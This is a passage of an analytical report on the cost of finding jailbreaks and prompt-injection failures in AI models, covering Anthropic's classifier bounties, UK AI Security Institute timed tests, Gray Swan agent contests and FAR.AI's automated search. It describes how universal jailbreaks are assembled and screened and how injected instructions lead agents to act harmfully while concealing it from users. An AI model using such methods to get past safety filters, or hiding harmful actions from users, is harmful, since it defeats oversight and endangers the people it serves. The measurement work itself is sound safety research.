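Skill may not be the whole explanation. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation. About 92% of the testers' successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the automated attacks with the testers. The study collected 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of effort unless a developer also counts the conversations that failed.

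Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. Those averages leave out the time spent on failures, which a cost per success has to include. For Cygnet, where a success took 16.5 minutes, the 70.4% success rate means 0.42 failed requests for every successful one. If each failed request took a half hour of tester time, the total time is about 29 minutes per success. If all three testers spent their half hours on it, the total is 54 minutes. At the assumed $100 an hour, the testers' pay is between $49 and $91 per success, compared with $27.50 when counting only successful attempts.

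The gap was much larger in a second experiment. The researchers took a model trained with a method meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and asked testers to recover that knowledge by getting correct answers to 43 questions. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found it hard to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average. But the success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defenses, including Cygnet at 70.4%, so the testers got correct answers to at most 30 of the 43 questions. That is at least eight hours of work per success, more than 20 times the average for a successful submission.

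Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need domain experience to recover highly technical knowledge. If so, a specialist paid five times as much as these testers would cost less per success if he or she could find one in under 96 minutes. The testers were professionals at attacking models and did well on general harms, so a red team that counts everyone with such experience as an expert can still lack the knowledge it needs.

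The study is dated in that its four defenses changed how the model itself behaved, and Li and colleagues added no separate filters. OpenAI's 2026 products combine a trained model with several monitoring systems, and the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5, much longer than 17 minutes.

### Whether the unit has changed

Those six hours produced much more than one harmful answer, though. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model used tools. A crowdworker's success in 2022 could be a single offensive remark. Counting each as one failure would mistake a difference in what was found for a rise in the cost of finding the same thing.

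A good objection to the twentyfold figure is that experts look for more serious failures, so a developer may be paying more per find because each is worth more. In the illustration, crowdworkers in the later round still cost only $40 per failure, against $200 for experts. But if only one crowdworker find in 100 were as serious as a typical expert find, crowdworkers would cost $4,000 per serious failure, 20 times as much as experts. The costs would be equal if one crowdworker find in five were that serious. So the cost per serious failure could fall even as the cost per failure rises.

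The objection applies to the change of staff and much less to the rise in hours. At Redwood, the search took twice as long after three rounds, even though the contractors and the definition of injury stayed the same.

A developer can measure how much of the change comes from the unit by having crowdworkers and experts attack the same version for one round, with the same reviewers applying the same standard to all the failures they find. Similarly, when one product replaces another in a price index, statisticians record both prices for a while so that they can join the two series. Without that overlap, the developer should start a new series when the experts arrive.

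Even when experts do the testing, the standard for a jailbreak can change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.6, a universal jailbreak had to produce prohibited output on several examples, and OpenAI then used longer tests to decide which jailbreaks to treat as most urgent. For Astra, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies block while leaving its abilities largely intact. OpenAI checked those abilities by testing whether the model could still exploit software flaws. The four organizations found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 but none in Astra that met the criteria. Astra may well be harder to break, but the stricter standard could also explain some of the difference.

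### Paying experts to read the answers

Judging an expert's findings takes another expert, and this can cost more than the crowdworkers' whole attack did. In the ChatGPT agent campaign, the 16 testers made 110 submissions they believed were unsafe and flagged another 69 they thought were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been unnecessarily cautious. Each submission came with a scoring guide tied to OpenAI's analysis of how someone might cause biological harm, and OpenAI scored the submissions with guidance from a subject-matter expert.

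That makes about 11 submissions to read for each one above the risk threshold. If a reviewer on the assumed $100 an hour needed 30 minutes for each, the reading would cost $8,950, or $559 per submission above the threshold. Some of those weren't failures, because OpenAI decided on manual review that its rules allowed the content. It fixed the problems in the rest, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. If four of the 16 were allowed, the reading would cost $746 per confirmed failure.

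Software can do some of the checking, but it is least reliable in the fields where experts cost the most. Li and colleagues used a language model for the final check on HarmBench, but graded the biology answers by hand because the model's instructions were not suited to judging hazardous biology. OpenAI had biology experts label the examples it uses to test its monitoring system for biological harm. For GPT-5.5, outside testers worked partly from scoring guides that other experts had written, which adds expert time before the first attack.

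Some of this spending produces tests that can be reused in later rounds. OpenAI turned difficult prompts from the biosafety testers into a fixed test. An earlier model, o4-mini, gave safe answers 77.9% of the time, and the release candidate for ChatGPT agent did so 87.9% of the time. Unsafe answers fell from about one in 4.5 prompts to one in 8. The test covers only the weaknesses that those 16 testers thought to look for.

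## Bounties, contests and timed expert tests

Developers can also pay outsiders to look for failures. In a bug bounty, a developer sets a target and a price list, and pays the people it admits only for what they find. In a contest, entrants compete for a fixed pool of prizes. Organizers of both often publish attempts, failures found and payouts, which companies rarely do for their own red teams. But prize money is a poor measure of cost, because most entrants earn nothing for their work.

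### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's bounty tested a filter placed around a chat model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read what the user sends and another to read the answer as the model writes it and stop it if it looks harmful. They wrote rules for which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content to block and which to allow. A language model generated training examples from these rules, so the filter needed far less human labeling than Llama 2 did.

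Anthropic recruited through the bug bounty company HackerOne. It received 800 applications, invited 405 people and estimates that 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Each participant had to find a single method to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that the same kind of model gives without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method made the model answer.

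The participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who filled in a survey about their hours. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the search took 4,720 hours. The cost per find depends on what counts as one:

| What counts as a find | Finds | Hours per find | Prize money per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any submitted report | 113 | 42 | $814 |
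| A report answering more than six questions | 9 | 524 | $10,200 |
| A report answering all ten | 0 | More than 4,720 | More than $92,000 |

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the higher bar because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to do serious harm. That is a good reason to judge danger by universal jailbreaks. But a lower bar works better for tracking cost, because a developer can compare nine finds with a later count but can't do much with zero.

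Even the nine reports may overstate the testers' success. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports mostly exploited the automated scoring rather than getting past the filter. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards provides, no report answered more than five questions.

One more report nearly counted as a tenth find. It seemed to answer everything, but Anthropic traced its success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The company didn't count it because the classifiers had worked. A developer who wants to know whether its product is safe should count it, since a user wouldn't care which part had failed.

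The hours are uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active and adjusted the totals using the survey. They add that people may have overstated their hours. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the estimate could miss a doubling in search time like the one Redwood measured. Anthropic's web page about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours, spread over two months.

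The testers searched for 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, finding one would take them at least about 1,570 hours on average, or at least about 1,080 hours using the low end of the interval.

The prizes came to about $19 per hour of searching, with an interval of $12 to $28. Anthropic paid its Upwork crowdworkers a similar rate, $20 an hour, in 2022, although many of the bounty's participants had far more experience. The average active participant spent 26 hours and earned about $500. At an assumed expert wage of $100 an hour, the same search would have cost $472,000, five times what Anthropic paid in prizes.

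The filter in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. Blocking so much must have made it harder to break.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public. According to The Decoder, it was due to run from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants, who had to get through eight levels, each with its own question. Four teams passed all eight and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what HackerOne calls a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two used several separate methods.

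That is about 75,000 chats and $13,750 per team that passed all the levels, or 300,000 chats and $55,000 if we count only the clear universal jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak turned up in about a week, after two months of searching had produced none. The defense had not necessarily become weaker, since the demonstration had eight questions instead of ten, attracted a different group of people, and probably used a different version of the filter. Sharma and colleagues describe improved classifiers that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and The Decoder presents the demonstration as a further test of that system.

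Before the demonstration, the researchers had replayed a sample of queries from the bounty against improved classifiers that used the bounty's rules. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues warned that this result might not be representative because nobody had designed those attacks for the new version. Participants in the demonstration, however, could look for new weaknesses.

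### Four defenses on one measure

Anthropic later tested four versions of its filter in the same way, producing the best public series on how the effort needed to find a vulnerability changes as a defense improves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query that red-teamers sent. It defines these as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, again with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

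The previous filter used separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's answer. Its successor, the exchange classifier, reads both together. The two-stage version saves money by using a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check whatever looks suspicious. The production version's first screen is cheaper still because it reads signals from inside the chat model.

The ranges in the last column assume that finds arrive independently:

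| Defense | Queries | Finds | Queries per find | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The number of queries per find rose almost fourfold, but all the ranges overlap. If the production version were no better than the last generation, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries. The result is firmer for the three newer versions combined, where testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. That is one per 124,000 queries, or 2.3 times as many queries per find as for the last generation. If all four versions were equally hard to break, chance would produce a gap this large less than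 one time in 20.

The newer filters probably made finds about half as common, but the data can't show that each version was better than the one before it.

The rules also changed halfway through, starting with the two-stage test. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring guides and stopped charging their queries against a limited credit. It raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Most of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, in which case the table understates how much harder the filters became to break. The lower reward for partial success could have had the opposite effect, because an attack that answers six questions still counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

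The safest comparisons are therefore between versions tested under the same rules. Queries per find rose 2.1-fold from the previous generation to the exchange classifier and 1.7-fold from the two-stage version to the production one. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The chat model behind the filter also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the filter provides most of the protection.

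The reported times show no clear trend, because they include only the people who succeeded. On the last-generation filter, the four attacks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours to develop, according to the people who found them. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours on the two-stage version, and the only one on the production version took 30.

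For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that everyone together spent 1,736 hours searching, which produced one find. That is 58 times the hours its discoverer reported. At the assumed $100 an hour, the total would cost $173,600, about five times the top prize.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the highest minimum discovery time of the four versions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because minimum times would tend to rise as finds became rarer even if no individual find took longer. With one find, the minimum is that find's time, while with 13 it is the time of the fastest or luckiest tester.

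The newer filters became harder to break without refusing more requests, which may be how Llama 2 became harder to break. The production version refused 0.050% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation, and needed 3.5% as much computing.

No tester in the bounty got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

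### Filters compared with retraining

None of these figures belongs in the same series as Meta's γ for Llama 2-Chat, where the red team attacked the chat model directly. Sharma and colleagues measured the difference by replaying a 10% sample of the first bounty's queries against several setups:

| Setup | Share of attacks that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model without safety training | About 16% | 6 |
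| Chat model with safety training | About 14% | 7 |
| Safety training and a filter on the user's messages | 2% | 50 |
| Safety training and filters on messages and answers | 0.5% | 200 |

Safety training raised the number of attempts per success by about a seventh, and adding the two filters then multiplied that number by 28. The comparison understates the effect of safety training because testers wrote these queries to get past the filters, often by making the question milder. That is probably why even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

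Still, a gap this large would obscure the effect of any retraining round described so far. If a developer adds filters between two rounds, it can continue the series by having some testers attack the chat model with the filters off.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute times its own experts, so its figures don't depend on who enters a contest or how large the prize is. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the older system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for the newer system, about 40 times as long. At the assumed $100 an hour, their pay would rise from about $17 to more than $700.

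The 40-fold increase is by far the steepest in any of the timed tests, but it rests on one search per system. The experts used an already public weakness against the older system, but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. The 10 minutes for the older system leave out the time someone else had spent discovering that weakness, so part of the increase is the difference between applying a known weakness and finding a new one.

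The two systems may also have come from different companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one "between model generations," which suggests successive versions of one product, but the institute itself refers only to two leading systems. The institute also found that the time needed to break recent models varied widely between providers, mainly because some companies had invested much more in their defenses. The cost of automated attacks also varies by model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated a cost of $58 per universal jailbreak for one model and $278 for another, and could give only lower limits for two more.

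The time depends on the topic, even for a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference is almost as large as the 40-fold difference between the two systems.

The institute's 2026 search on GPT-5.5 took six hours, slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test. But it covered cybersecurity rather than biology, so the two figures can't show whether searches have become longer or shorter.

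The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of the report, whereas Anthropic's first bounty found none in thousands of hours. Some of the gap may come from the bar for success and the prototype's high refusal rate, and the rest probably comes from skill. The institute's testers do this work full time, often for several developers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the institute for testing versions of Anthropic's filter. The bounty's limit of about 1,100 hours per universal jailbreak shouldn't be applied to testers with that experience.

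### Contests that attack AI agents

The largest public contests have targeted agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending email, buying goods or changing files. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judging partner. Entrants tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports almost 2,000 participants.

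A later contest, also on Gray Swan's platform, involved both the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It lasted three weeks and covered 13 models. It tested only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives rounded totals of more than 250,000 attempts and more than 400 participants. The exact figures below come from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

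| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Attempts per success hardly changed, but the contests differed in too many ways to conclude that agents had become no safer. The models were mostly new, and so were the scenarios. The 2025 contest also let people attack an agent directly by chatting with it. According to the paper, 5.7% of these direct attacks succeeded, compared with 27.1% of indirect ones.

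The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%, or about eight attempts per success, while Gray Swan's totals imply 3.5%, or 29 attempts. According to the paper, it divides by user sessions and Gray Swan divides by chats, which may explain the gap. Comparing contests therefore requires checking what the organizers counted as an attempt.

The later contest also set a higher bar for success. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its reply to the user from revealing it. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts achieved the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the check on the reply. The check therefore doubled the number of attempts per success, from about 6 to 12. By the same calculation, it quadrupled the number for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, from about 50 to 200.

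### Repeats and distinct finds

In the later contest, successes accumulated in a nearly straight line for every model. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. The depletion model predicts the same pattern when repeats are counted, because nobody repaired the language models during the contest. The organizers removed only exact copies, so an attack with one word changed counted again. One template produced 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

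For several models, the line also became steeper at some point, possibly because someone had found a method that worked and reused it. This is the sudden fall in cost predicted in the theory section for testers who learn. A few people seem to have had a large influence. One person produced all 63 of those near-identical successes.

Counting each combination of model and scenario once gives a rough number of distinct failures. In the 2025 contest, entrants broke all 22 models in all 44 scenarios, or 968 combinations. Each combination took about 1,860 attempts and $177 in prizes, 64 times as much as each success when repeats are counted. The five leading entrants tied at 924 distinct breaks each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Because 924 is exactly 21 times 44, they had probably broken every combination that counted toward the ranking.

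In the later contest, entrants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues report. If the 12,000 attempts against it were spread evenly, each of the other 24 scenarios received about 320 without a success. By the rule of three, a success in any one of them would then take at least about 110 attempts on average. Entrants could choose what to attack, so the attempts were spread unevenly, and the limit is weaker for scenarios that drew fewer of them.

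A successful attack on a hard model can be more useful than one on an easy model. When Dziemian and colleagues reused successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with several models to test could make 200 attempts on the hardest one to find a method that may also work on the others.

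### Older and newer models in the same contest

Gray Swan hid the models' names in 2025, and all the entrants worked in the same month under the same rules. Comparing an older and a newer model from one developer within that contest is therefore much fairer than comparing two separate red-teaming exercises:

| Developer | Older model | Chats per success | Newer model | Chats per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
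| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 41 | GPT-4.5 | 39 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | Llama 3.3 70B | 15 |

Only Anthropic's newer model was harder to break, by about 15%. These pairs aren't consecutive red-teaming rounds, and the models differ in size and purpose, but they show that failures don't automatically become harder to find with a new release, even at companies that red-team every model. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found almost no relationship in the contest's data between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

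The differences between companies were much larger than the change from one generation of updates. Attacks succeeded about three times as often against Meta's older model as against Anthropic's.

### What the prizes leave out

Dividing a prize pool by the number of successes gives a price per success that depends mainly on turnout. Gray Swan announced a pool and shared it out, so if twice as many people had entered and found twice as many successes, each success would have appeared to cost half as much, even though the models were just as hard to break.

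The money was also shared unevenly. Gray Swan paid 161 people in 2025, and the ten highest-ranked entrants received about $53,700, almost a third of the total. Roughly 1,800 people took part without being paid, though they got practice and a chance at a job interview, which Gray Swan and the UK institute offered to the top ten.

Neither contest published the hours entrants spent, but Anthropic's production test, in which testers averaged 114 queries an hour, allows a rough estimate. At that speed, a success would have taken 15 minutes in the 2025 contest and 17 minutes in the later one. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic once paid crowdworkers, that time would cost $5.07 and $5.51 per success, compared with prizes of $2.77 and $4.63. The gap may be wider, because contest entrants worked through a web page and were probably slower than Anthropic's testers, who could send queries from their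 own software.

The totals also omit the cost of judging. In 2025, automated judges decided most cases, and the UK institute's staff reviewed every appeal by hand. Some successes could not be repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If exactly half did, the prize money per repeatable success would be double the figure in the table.

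A very well-defended model could attract fewer contestants, or only the most confident, because people who expect to spend 30 hours without winning anything may not enter. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of failures found whether the model resisted attack or the best attackers didn't take part. Paying some testers by the hour alongside the prizes would help, since they would keep working when the chance of winning was poor.

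Repeating a contest doesn't by itself produce results that can be compared over time. Gray Swan had repeated the later contest several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the AI developer Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty with large prizes on the same kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues plan to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the tests relevant but means that the target, the task and probably the entrants all change with each edition. Keeping one old model and a few old scenarios in each edition would show how much of any change comes from the entrants.

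## Automated searches and their computing costs

A developer can run the same attack software against every new model, whereas contest entrants change from one edition to the next. The software needs no prize money, so the direct cost of a search is what the provider charges for the model's answers, which can be very little. But someone also has to build the software, define what counts as a successful attack and update the software as models improve. A cost per failure that omits this work understates the cost of automated searches.

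### What FAR.AI paid per jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, whose estimates of $58 and $278 appeared in the previous section, tested four leading models in June and July 2026: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team broke known attacks into 67 building blocks and recombined them into 1,500 candidates. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it drew harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

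Trying every candidate on all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million attempts across the four models, so the team screened them first. It tested each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. This first screen used 240,000 attempts. The team then tested the remaining candidates on 24 more requests and ran the full test on those that worked on at least half of them. Screening loses few effective candidates, because one that truly works 75% of the time would fail the first screen only about 3% of the time.

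The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of finds. The ranges below assume that finds are independent, but many candidates share building blocks, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $45 to $75 |
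| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $176 to $469 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |

Multiplying the average cost per find by the number of finds gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals cover charges for using the models but not staff or tooling. Timm and colleagues say their estimates assume an attacker who already has their toolkit. Outside experts also had to review half of the 360 requests, and five of the team's red-teamers had to label answers by hand. If adapting the toolkit to a new round took 40 hours at the assumed expert wage of $100 an hour, the $4,000 would add $63 to the cost of each Grok find and $222 to the cost of each Gemini find.

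### A price for the first jailbreak

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first:

expected cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate × correction for near-copies

The formula models an attacker who tests one candidate at a time on eight requests. If at least four work, the attacker continues to 103 attempts to confirm that the candidate is reliable, and stops at the first candidate that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many attempts, a candidate that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that works 75% of the time has a 5% chance.

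Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, one candidate in 10 survives the screen and one in 20 proves universal. The attacker tries 20 candidates on average. Each takes 8 attempts to screen, and those that survive take 95 more, for an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. The search takes 350 attempts and costs $17.50. Without the screen, every candidate would need all 103 attempts and the search would cost $103.

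The correction raises the estimated cost when successful candidates resemble each other. The similarity of two candidates is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. For example, if a model has two equally strong successful candidates with a similarity of one half, they count as 1.33 candidates, and the estimated cost rises by half, from $17.50 to $26.25.

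Near-copies don't slow down someone who draws candidates at random from this pool, because any success ends the search. The correction is better understood as a judgment about how exposed a model is. If all the successes against a model depend on one weakness, its developer might be able to stop them with one fix.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
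|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Screening makes the first jailbreak roughly five to eleven times cheaper, but the cost also depends on how the screen is set up. When the team raised the number of screening attempts from 8 to 30, the median cost across the domains rose from $164 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $979 for Gemini. A developer who changed the screen between rounds could therefore report a doubling in cost like Redwood's without any change in the model.

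The choice of measure makes an even bigger difference. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives an average of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The formula gives $206 for the same model and domain, or $954 without screening, which is about 40 times the average. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to jailbreak by average cost, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains with finds, perhaps because many of the finds were near-copies. The models rank in the same order under every method the team tried, but the ranking of domains within a model changes.

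The announcement also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that drew harmful information in every domain tested, but a candidate counted if it succeeded in just one domain, and no candidate met the 75% bar against Grok 4.5 in biology.

None of the random or expert-designed candidates worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula gives only a lower limit of $14,200 per domain for these models. The team used the rule of three, which treats zero successes as if about three candidates had worked. The limit is the same wherever no candidate worked, regardless of the model or whether the attacker screens candidates. It therefore depends on the size of the test and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

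### Errors by the automated judges

Software also judged the answers, which saved much expert time. When the team compared the software's judgments with human labels on 600 answers, it had wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Missing successful attacks makes the model's failures look more expensive to find.

The judges' misses matter most for attacks that score near the 75% bar. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert-designed candidates passed the bar in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judges missed only 11% of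 the successes.

The human labelers were red-teamers without specialist knowledge of the five domains, and they didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues argue that jailbroken answers from the most capable models lose little quality. Even so, a failure found by FAR.AI has passed a weaker check than the expert review OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT agent, and adding such a review would raise the cost.

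### What one expert added

The 500 expert-designed candidates came from a single red-teamer, who chose combinations that tend to work in practice. To keep the set broad, the red-teamer had to spread them evenly over 23 basic types of attack.

| Model | Random candidates that worked | Candidates per find | Expert-designed candidates that worked | Candidates per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 16 | 385 of 500 | 1.3 |
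| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 56 | 231 of 500 | 2.2 |

The expert's candidates succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often against Gemini, which could easily justify the cost of the expert's time. If each design took five minutes at $100 an hour, all 500 would cost about $4,200. Each candidate might also cost $20 to run, far more than the average of about $4 or $5 for a random one, because more of the expert's candidates survived to the longer tests. Under these assumptions, each find would cost $37 for Grok 4.5 and $61 for Gemini, compared with $58 and $278 from the random search.

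The expert probably didn't find 12 or 26 times as many distinct weaknesses, though. The expert's candidates almost always did well in the domains where random candidates did well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the ten combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert's choices improved attacks on weak points the random search had already found. Paying for the expert makes sense for a developer who wants many working examples to train on, but the random search could show much of which domains are weak.

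### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

The team had run the same candidate attacks against Grok 4.3 about two weeks before it tested Grok 4.5. Contractors might have learned something in those two weeks, but the attacks stayed the same, so any change in the number of failures found comes almost entirely from the model and the filters around it.

In biology, the expert-designed search found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more of them overall. A single average cost for each version would have shown only that the newer one was cheaper to break. Developers should report the cost for each domain so that an average doesn't hide an improvement in one of them. The drop in biology may not reflect ten separate repairs, because candidates share building blocks and one fix might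 have stopped all ten.

The tests are less informative about the companies with the strongest defenses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and their successors later resisted every attack tried. The results for both generations are censored, so comparing them can't show whether the newer models are harder to break.

GPT-5.5 also shows how far such a limit can be from what a skilled person needs. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke that model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, which would cost $600 for one tester at the assumed $100 an hour. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its tests, and the two organizations used different requests. But FAR.AI also chose its candidates in advance and left out methods that adjust after a refusal, which cost more and work better against strong defenses. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's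 *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

### People and software on the same puzzles

FAR.AI didn't time people working without software, so its prices don't show whether automated attacks cost less than manual ones. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks using 13 months of records from Crucible, a free site where anyone can try to make a protected chat model break its rules. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

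Users who sent at least some of their attacks with software they wrote solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates count each user once per challenge, however many attempts it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, and one person made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

Automated sessions used many more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8.0 in a manual one, but the automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the recorded total. If the manual average is correct, about 63,000 attempts remain for the automated sessions, or 72 each.

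The same totals work out to roughly 50 manual attempts for each challenge solved by hand and 260 automated attempts for each one solved with software. The extra attempts hardly matter if a query costs a fraction of a cent and a person's time costs $20 or $100 an hour, but they could matter for attacks on an expensive model with long answers.

The median solve took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with software. These times start at a user's first submission to a challenge, so they exclude any time spent writing the software before that. But people who solve a challenge in a minute or two have no reason to automate it, so the software was left with the harder ones. Two challenges were never solved by hand, but 9 of 16 users solved one of them with software and 11 of 22 solved the other.

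It isn't clear which kinds of challenge favor people. Mulla and colleagues report that software was faster where the model was connected to an outside system and people were faster at systematic searching. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say software had the advantage in systematic searching. They also give a manual solve time of 167 minutes for one of the two challenges that, according to their table, nobody solved by hand. The records support a weaker conclusion, that people are quick with the easy challenges and software keeps going on some of the hard ones.

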